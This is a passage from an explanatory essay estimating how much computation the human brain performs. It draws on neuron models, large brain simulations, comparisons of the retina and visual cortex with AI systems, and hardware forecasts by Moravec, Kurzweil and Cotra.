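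*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that a signal can act on the area below in as little as 10 ms, so 30 ms is enough time for about three crossings. Networks without loops predicted the late part of the neurons' responses poorly, but much deeper networks and shallower networks with loops did better. This is what one would expect if the brain gets extra steps by passing signals through the same circuits again. The delay alone doesn't prove this, because a weak signal might take longer to build up.

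Feedback may help even with easier pictures. In one version of the animal task, a second image appeared right after the photograph. Experimenters think this interrupts feedback while leaving the forward sweep mostly intact. The second image impaired performance more when the animal was further away in the scene.

An estimate based on synaptic events doesn't need an extra allowance for recurrence, because it already counts the spikes that arrive at feedback synapses. A difficult picture takes more operations in total because it takes longer to process, but the number per second need not change. Inferring the amount of computation from the number of neurons in a region is a mistake, because it assumes that each neuron runs only once per picture.

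### Many settings, one rhythm

Loops also make a circuit's behaviour hard to predict from its parts. The pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters is a small network of neurons that produces the rhythm for part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Some versions with widely different combinations produced nearly identical rhythms.

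Carlsmith takes this as evidence that a computer could do a circuit's job without copying every biological detail precisely. The settings can still matter, though. A strong synapse in one version may make up for a weak current elsewhere in the circuit, so someone who combined measurements from several animals might end up with a model that doesn't work. The result also doesn't directly reduce the number of operations, since every version used the same equations.

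Eve Marder, one of the three researchers, told Carlsmith that an animal has to change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, for example from walking slowly to walking quickly. She thinks the biophysical details exist partly to make this possible. Most computer models can't reproduce these transitions, so matching a steady rhythm may be too easy a test of a model.

She also objects to treating fast and slow processes separately, because they interact in a living circuit. Neuroscientists separate them partly to keep experiments and simulations manageable. The estimate for neuromodulators above is low because it assumes one update per second. If the interactions required a model to update neuromodulators every millisecond, the estimate would rise from 1.7 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Chemicals that take minutes to act probably don't need such frequent updates, but nobody has a good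 enough model of how the fast and slow processes interact to check.

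## Simulations of brain tissue and what they cost

Most of the estimates so far multiply the number of neurons or synapses by an assumed number of operations. Simulations provide a partial check because they are programs that run on real machines. The largest now have as many neurons as the human brain. The computation a simulation requires depends on how detailed each neuron is and how often the program updates each part.

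### Updating at every time-step or at every spike

A program can update a synapse at every time step or only when a spike arrives. With 1 ms steps, updating all the brain's synapses at every step takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Updating them only at spikes takes one update per synaptic event, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer. With 0.1 ms steps, the gap would be ten times wider, because shorter steps don't change the number of spikes.

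Updating only at spikes works if the program can calculate what happened since the last spike. This is easy for a current that decays exponentially. If the last spike came 500 ms ago, the program multiplies the stored current by e^(−500/τ) once, instead of multiplying it by a constant at each of 500 one-millisecond steps. This doesn't work for an NMDA receptor, because its current depends on a voltage that other inputs keep changing.

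Skipping time-steps is harder for a whole neuron, because any of its thousands of inputs might make it fire. IBM's 2009 cortical simulator, which Carlsmith describes, therefore updated every neuron at each step but updated a synapse only when a spike arrived. For 10¹¹ neurons and steps of 1 ms, that means 10¹⁴ neuron updates a second, about as many as there are synaptic events. Paul Christiano suggested reducing the number of neuron updates by collecting a neuron's inputs over several steps and then working out which spikes it would have fired.

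### What different neuron models cost

The amount of computation needed to update a simulated neuron depends on the model. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) counts the operations that common models need for each simulated millisecond. It also compares which of 20 firing behaviours they can reproduce, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under a constant input, or firing when inhibition ends. No model has to show all 20 at once, because some exclude each other.

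The table combines his counts with Carlsmith's figures for the simplest and the most detailed models. It includes only the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, so the computation for synapses is additional.

| Model | FLOPs per ms | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | What it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rectifier, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10¹³ | an average firing rate, without individual spikes |
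| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | steady firing that speeds up with stronger input |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | also delayed spikes and a threshold that depends on recent activity |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10¹⁵ | all 20 behaviours, with suitable settings |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ | also the shape of each spike and the ion currents that produce it |
| Detailed compartmental | about 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁴ | also dendritic spikes and the effect of where inputs arrive |

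The Izhikevich model has two variables, the voltage v and a recovery variable u that pulls the voltage down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

I is the input, and time is in milliseconds. When v reaches 30 mV, the program records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. With a large d, each spike makes the next one harder to trigger, so the neuron fires more slowly under constant input. Other values of a, b, c and d make the neuron fire in bursts or spike after inhibition.

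The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 90 times as many operations as Izhikevich's two-equation model, because it calculates several ion currents separately and needs time steps of about 0.1 ms to trace the shape of a spike. Izhikevich argues that his equations can be converted into a class of such models by a change of variables. But a model that can produce the right kinds of firing pattern doesn't necessarily predict when a particular neuron will fire in a living brain.

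The number of operations also depends on how accurate the timing has to be. Carlsmith cites a study in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed steps as short as 0.001 ms to synchronise correctly with standard methods of calculation. At 5 FLOPs per step, simulating 10¹¹ of these simple neurons would take 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the table gives for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

The last row is the least reliable. Carlsmith marked it with question marks because he got it by taking the computation needed to run Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network and multiplying it by about 1,000. They reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model it imitated. But a program can run faster because it suits the chip better, even if it doesn't need fewer operations.

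### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, about what it would take to copy a particular brain into a computer. They estimated the computation needed at several levels of detail. Participants at a 2007 workshop considered three of these levels the most plausible. AI Impacts gives the estimates for these three, with the year in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a supercomputer to be fast enough for each.

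| Level | What the simulation follows | FLOP/s | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and ion currents throughout each cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | also the concentrations of chemicals in the cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 |

The lowest figure, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, comes from updating 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, at one operation each. Updating synapses only when spikes occur would reduce this figure by a factor of 1,000 or more. For more detailed simulations, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10²⁷ FLOP/s to track the states of protein complexes and 10⁴³ FLOP/s to model the random behaviour of single molecules.

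The workshop's preference came from an informal poll. Carlsmith notes that the attendees were probably not typical of neuroscientists, since the workshop was about brain emulation. They gave their opinions on where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant detail, and nobody had evidence that could settle the question.

Supercomputers have passed the first level, though later than expected. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, has a peak speed of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The second level requires about 3,700 times that speed. Supercomputers would have to double in speed every seven months to reach it by 2033.

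### The largest simulations

The biggest simulations differ more in the detail of their neurons than in the size of the computers.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | 32 graphics chips of JUSUF, Germany |
| Random network (2025) | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | point | 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, Italy |
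| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | compartmental | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, Japan |
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 48 trillion | point | 14,012 graphics chips, China |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | 18,432 nodes of LineShine, China |

(A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.)

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues describe the two European runs in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). The macaque model represents each of 32 areas of visual cortex by a patch of one square millimetre, and runs about 15 times slower than real time. The random network has no such anatomy and is used to test how well the software handles larger networks. From the random network's memory use, Golosio and colleagues project that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and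 10¹⁴ synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the team had already demonstrated a network of that size on JUPITER, but the largest run in the paper had about 1% as many neurons.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the largest network in *CerebroSim*, with as many neurons as the whole human brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which Izhikevich considered one of the worst models for simulations because they reproduce so few behaviours. The main part of the run took just under 50 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time it covered, so its slowdown is unknown. The computer sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ because the number of operations needed to simulate one second of brain activity also depends on the slowdown.

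The mouse simulation has about 10,000 times fewer neurons but needed a machine of similar scale, because each neuron consists of many compartments. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes it as following ion flows and voltages within the branches of each cell. It sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One news summary, *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, reports that a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. If the two figures describe the same run, they give a cost per neuron:

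7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 32 s = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per simulated second

2.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 9 million neurons = 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per neuron

That would be 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons, several hundred times less than Carlsmith's very rough estimate of 10²⁴. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the mouse neurons may have fewer compartments than the layer 5 neuron he had in mind. But the figure from the run is better evidence of how much computation compartmental models need, because it comes from a working program.

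This amount of computation is also close to the 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of the seven-layer network that imitated a single neuron. On these figures, the network saved little or no arithmetic compared with simulating a neuron directly. At the speed of the Fugaku run, simulating one second of activity in 86 billion such neurons would take about three and a half days.

### Memory and messages

The simulations use only a small part of these machines' arithmetic capacity. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the program achieved about 1% of that. The mouse simulation achieved about 2% of Fugaku's speed.

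The macaque model illustrates how wide the gap can be. Suppose that each of its neurons takes 5 FLOPs per step of 0.1 ms, and that each synapse receives one spike a second at 1 FLOP each. One second of activity then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. The 32 graphics chips were V100s, which perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, so in the 15 seconds they needed they could have performed about 5 × 10¹⁶. That is some 200,000 times as many. (The V100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies large tables of low-precision numbers, which a spiking network doesn't require, so nobody could close the whole gap with better software.)

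One reason for the gap is that the program has to look up each synapse in memory. When a neuron fires, its spike affects thousands of other neurons, whose voltages are scattered across memory. For each one, the program fetches the synapse and the neuron's voltage, then performs perhaps a single addition. Feng and colleagues describe this step as limited mainly by memory. They sped it up by placing the synapses in the fastest part of memory and fetching the next ones before the program needed them.

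Sending spikes between computers also takes time, and Golosio and colleagues call it the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. In CerebroSim, the average message between processes holds 357 bytes. Network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues bundled small messages that were going the same way. They also took advantage of the brain's signal delays. If a spike takes 10 ms to reach its target in the model, the program can send it at any time before it is due, while calculating something else. These changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster, depending on the test, without changing the model.

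A network also has to fit into memory to run. Golosio and colleagues needed 32 V100s for the macaque model because each could hold only one of the 32 areas. The same model could run on as few as eight chips with more memory. For the whole-brain model, Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes, which have about 2,650 terabytes of memory in total, or 26 bytes per synapse. Storing a synapse's strength takes a byte or less, but the program also has to store where the synapse leads and how long the spike takes to get there. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues inferred for a synapse's strength. A program can shorten these addresses by numbering the neurons on each node separately.

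The program can save memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires instead of storing them, though this takes more arithmetic. It uses a random-number formula that starts from the same number each time, so the synapses always have the same targets, strengths and delays. Izhikevich's earlier simulation regenerated its wiring at every step, and Feng and colleagues developed a faster version of the idea. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original.

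The method works only if the synapses never change. No formula can reproduce a strength that a synapse has learned, so a brain model that learns must store and update its 10¹⁴ or more strengths. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set its parameters across the whole brain. A useful model of the same size would therefore probably need more memory than theirs did.

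Some engineers are trying to avoid the problem by placing memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) takes this approach and cites another specialised design that ran a model of a small piece of cortex 20 times faster than real time. Such results suggest that large simulations are slow more because of how computers are designed than because of the amount of computation.

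### What a simulation has to get right

The amount of computation a simulation needs hardly depends on whether the model works. A network takes roughly the same number of operations whether its synaptic weights are learned or random, as long as the neurons fire at similar rates. Simulating 86 billion neurons is therefore no evidence that the network can see, remember or speak, and if it can't, that is no evidence that it needs more FLOP/s.

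CerebroSim is close to the random case. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set the number of neurons in about 20,000 small regions and how strongly the regions connect. They drew the individual synaptic strengths and delays from bell-shaped distributions and kept the network active with random input. The network performs no task, so they report firing patterns from 5,638 neurons, which were more regular in a "normal" version of the model than in an "epilepsy" version. They acknowledge that simulations of this kind appear not to match brain scans of real activity.

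The mouse simulation has more realistic neurons, but it too shows only the cortex at rest. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, where the principal researchers work, announced it with the claim that "understanding the brain means, quite literally, being able to build one". Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, was more cautious, telling GeekWire that a successful run doesn't make a model "complete or accurate". He thought that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain were now technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take far more experimental data.

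Small animals are a better test of what simulations lack besides computing power, because simulating them takes little computation. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, far less than a phone can perform. Even at Carlsmith's highest figure for a compartmental model, 10¹³ FLOP/s per neuron, thirty V100 GPUs would be enough.

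Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are but leaves out the chemicals that change how a circuit behaves and most of the synapses' strengths. Researchers have to measure these or infer them from the worm's activity.

The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons. Simulating them as Izhikevich neurons would take around 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Simple spiking models based on the map have correctly identified neurons involved in feeding and grooming, so wiring alone can predict some functions. Predicting which neurons take part in a behaviour is still much easier than reproducing everything a fly does. The map also includes only chemical synapses and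 not gap junctions, which determine whether the fly's five wing neurons fire together or in turn.

Larson's experience with the worm made him doubt that very simple neuron models would be enough. He also warned that the successes of such models may be misleading, because researchers may have succeeded mainly with circuits that happen to be simple. Carlsmith offers another explanation, that the successes come mostly from circuits close to the senses and muscles, where experimenters can measure inputs and outputs. If he is right, progress on the rest of the brain depends more on better recordings than on faster computers.

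## Comparing AI systems with the brain, and the forecasts that followed

CerebroSim has as many neurons as a human brain but performs no task. Another kind of estimate starts with a machine that already does something a part of the brain does. If the machine needs C operations per second and that part is a fraction p of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is C/p. For example, if a machine needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s.

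Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Its advantage is that we don't need to know what a synapse or a dendrite computes. But it assumes that the machine does everything the corresponding part of the brain does, and that the rest of the brain needs as much computation for its size. Both assumptions are doubtful in every comparison so far.

### Moravec's retina

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly well understood and robots need to do something similar. It sends its results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100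 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

10⁶ cells × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the estimate for the brain is

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec's estimate depends as much on the scaling factor as on the vision programs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Anders Sandberg objected that the tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier, but Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams. With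 Sarpeshkar's figure, the ratio falls to about 4,000 and the estimate to 4 × 10¹².

Moravec's estimate allows each of 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions a second. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, but said the estimate was for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. He also noted that 10¹⁴ synapses storing a byte each would give the brain one byte of memory for each instruction per second, the usual ratio in computers. This match is weak support for his estimate, because the ratio in computers reflects what customers want to buy.

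Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. People can also detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, although they can't distinguish separate images at that rate. Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ therefore leaves out some of what the retina does, but it's hard to say how much computation the missing functions would add. Some may need little. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can describe how the retina adapts to light.

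### Networks fitted to retinal cells

More recent models, which try to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells, need far more computation. Carlsmith examined two of them. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses to natural images at more than 0.7, close to the 0.8 that Carlsmith gives for the retina's own reliability.

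That network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. Most of the computation is in its first layer, which all the cells share, so predicting the responses of more cells adds little. A typical experiment records about ten cells, so the network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. If the same network could predict the responses of 2,500 cells, the total for a million would be only about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the lower figure but wasn't sure how to choose the number of cells.

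The other model, published by Batty and colleagues in 2017, predicts the activity of cells in the primate retina and captures about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. It performs about 10⁵ FLOPs for every 0.83 ms of activity, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. If each ganglion cell needs its own copy of the model, simulating the retina would take 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The table shows Carlsmith's results when he scaled up each estimate in different ways.

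| Scaled by | Brain compared with retina | Moravec (10⁹ for the retina) | Salamander network (10¹³) | Primate network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ times | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

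The estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, all from one piece of tissue that weighs less than half a gram.

The higher figures probably overstate the computation needed to do the retina's job. Networks trained to imitate a single cortical neuron were thousands of times larger than necessary, and nobody designed the retinal networks to be small either. Image classifiers that run on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s take in about 150,000 numbers per picture, compared with 2,500 for the salamander network, and also identify the object. But the retinal networks have processed only small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changes in light, so a full replacement for the retina might need additions. Carlsmith treats the estimates based on them as weak evidence for a figure above his main range.

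The retina may also not be representative of the rest of the brain. Its cells have fewer connections than those in the cortex, and signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction. It also changes less with experience, which Carlsmith considers an especially important difference. Scaling by synapses accounts for the fewer connections, but no scaling factor accounts for learning. Moravec thought scaling up from the retina could instead overestimate the brain's computation, because vision is so important to animals that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina experts told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

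### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex resembles the rest of the cortex more closely than the retina does, but its function is harder to define. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's top five labels include the correct one about 95% of the time, close to the best human score he found. The network uses 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their pace.

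The calculation then needs two numbers that nobody has measured: the share of the brain's capacity that goes into classifying pictures, and how much more computation the network would need to do it as well as a person. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that classification takes 1% of the visual cortex. He guesses that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the share of the brain is 0.01 to 0.1%. With 100 times more computation for human-level performance, the result is

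10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

| Case | Assumed share of the brain | Extra computation | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Similarities between AI systems and the brain give some reason to compare them. In a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, a network trained to classify images predicted about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. Artificial networks and the brain also both contain elements that respond to edges at particular angles.

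But the pictures explained little of the neurons' activity. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons, and the picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. The average in that half was 28%, so the network's share of all the variation is roughly 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7%. Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects other work the neurons do. In mice, the same area also responds to the animal's movements and to where the animal seems to think it is in a maze.

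The network's 95% accuracy is also misleading. Image classifiers of the time did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs designed to avoid the biases of the usual test sets. The factor in the middle case comes from a network that did better using about 100 times as much computation. The factor of 1,000 in the high case is a guess. Locating several objects in a picture, which people do effortlessly, took a leading network of the time 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 uses to identify one.

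Carlsmith's most serious doubt is whether the share of the brain is a meaningful number. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may have no answer, so even "a tiny fraction" may be wrong. Still, to get well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one would have to assume that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of the primary visual cortex. He takes this as weak evidence that the range he estimated by counting signals at synapses isn't much too low.

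### Speech and translation

The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with other tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on how advanced AI might develop. He used one system that transcribes speech and another that translates between languages. The table gives the figures as Carlsmith reports them, and a comparison that Kurzweil published in 2005.

| Task | FLOP/s of the machine | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
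|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 10⁹ | over 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second (Drexler) | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |

Drexler, as quoted by AI Impacts, concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". That is 100 to 1,000 times his figures for speech and translation.

The margin has to cover a lot, because a person who listens to a sentence also understands it, notices the speaker's mood and may remember what was said for years, whereas the speech system only produced text. The system's 10⁹ FLOP/s accounts for only one result of listening, so dividing it by the share of the brain involved in listening gives too low a figure for the whole brain.

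The choice of task can distort the result even more. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes a computer one operation but takes a person minutes and a great many spikes, so a comparison based on arithmetic would give a figure for the brain that is far too low. Vision and speech are fairer tests because people are good at them, but engineers had managed to automate both by 2019. If engineers first automate the tasks that need the least computation, estimates based on those tasks will be too low.

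### A language model in 2026

Language models can do many tasks that Drexler's examples could not, such as answering questions, writing programs and solving mathematical problems. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, or parameters, so anyone can count them. In many large models, only some of the parameters are active for each token. An active parameter usually takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 49 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second needs

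2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 100 = 9.8 × 10¹², or about 10¹³ FLOP/s

This calculation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Without attention, one token takes about as much arithmetic as Drexler allowed for translating a whole sentence.

The choice of 100 tokens a second is arbitrary. At four tokens a second, roughly the pace of speech, the same model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. But many models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so to answer as quickly as a person, they may have to generate tokens much faster than a person speaks.

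As with brain simulations, memory is the tighter limit. If each active parameter takes one byte, the chip has to read 49 billion bytes for every token, or 4.9 × 10¹² bytes a second. That is about five times what the RTX 4090 can manage, although the card has more than enough arithmetic capacity. (Companies that serve many users at once can use each parameter for several of them every time they read it.)

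Such models know more facts and languages than any one person, and they write faster. They are less reliable on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published in February 2026, reported that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a full day. In May METR put the strongest model it had measured at 16 hours or more, and said its current tasks couldn't reliably measure longer times. METR's tasks are mostly about software. Developers don't publish the size of the models that score highest, so the figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s may not apply to those models.

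A brain also does much that a language model doesn't. The model has no body to control, and its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas a brain learns all the time. One could try to correct for this by assuming that the model does the work of only part of the brain. If that part is 10%, the whole brain would perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and if it is 1%, 10¹⁵. But the share is hard to estimate, especially for a machine that exceeds people at some tasks and falls short at others.

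The calculation is more useful without the scaling. If a model running at 10¹³ FLOP/s does a task as well as a person, then 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for that task, however much the brain uses. Other things people do may need more.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec began making these estimates in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec instead worked out how fast a computer would have to be and how soon people could afford one.

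Moravec first estimated the brain's computation at 10¹² operations a second, by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In the 1980s he raised his estimate to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. By the time he raised it again, to 10¹⁴, the price of computing had begun to fall faster, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

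These dates have held up well. The V100, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs ten times as many operations as his forecast from the 1980s required. The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 and comes close to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. (Moravec counted instructions, which aren't exactly FLOPs, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.)

Kurzweil was less accurate about hardware. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he expected a computer costing about $1,000 to match it around 2020. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 2,000 times less. Most of that gap comes from the high firing rate he assumed. If he had assumed 1 Hz, the gap would have been a factor of ten. His best-known forecast, that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, can't be judged yet.

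Neither man thought that hardware was enough. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. Moravec expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to process the training data and produce software that every robot could copy. That is close to how companies now develop AI. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train. A machine that sustained Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 30 years to do that training, and a thousand of them would need 12 days.

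Moravec was wrong about who would use the largest computers. In 1998 he expected AI research to wait until computing power became cheap, because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones already existed. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can sell copies of it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

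A forecast based only on the hardware needed to run a human-level system leaves out the much larger amount needed to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to include it. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.) Carlsmith's estimate was one of her starting points. The core of her model multiplies three quantities:

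training FLOPs = FLOP/s to run the system × seconds per training example × number of examples

The first is based on the brain. The second is how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait a year. Lengthening the wait from a second to a year multiplies the computation needed for training by about 30 million. The third depends on how many examples large networks need, which Cotra estimated from trends in machine learning.

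She also considered quite different anchors for the computation that training would take. One was the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years (10⁹ seconds), that is 10²⁴ FLOPs, only ten times what GPT-3 took. Another was all the computation performed by the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much training, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

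### Do brains and machines use computation too differently?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejected the whole approach. In his view, brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs. The multiplication example illustrates the point. He also thought that a new method could make all the calculations irrelevant. Alexander compares this with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 but which engineers could build by 1920. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky claims that a machine as intelligent and fast as a human would need very little computing power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do most things people can.)

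Byrnes argues in the same article that the brain's computation is still a good upper bound on what such a machine needs, which fits Carlsmith's aim of finding an amount that is enough. This argument works fairly well for estimating the computation needed to run a system, but less well for predicting when one will be built, because a machine can be powerful enough for years before anyone knows how to program or train it. Cotra deals with this by assuming that training with enough computation produces the right software, but the anatomy of the brain can't support that assumption.

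Alexander replies that no new method of the kind he took Yudkowsky to predict has appeared since. He says AI has improved mainly because companies built larger data centres, and that better algorithms have acted like a multiplier on computing power, as Cotra assumed. The main surprise was that, around 2024, models began to improve by using more computation while answering, which he considers too small a change to overturn Cotra's model. He does credit Yudkowsky's argument for expecting AI before the 2050s, which was that if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first.

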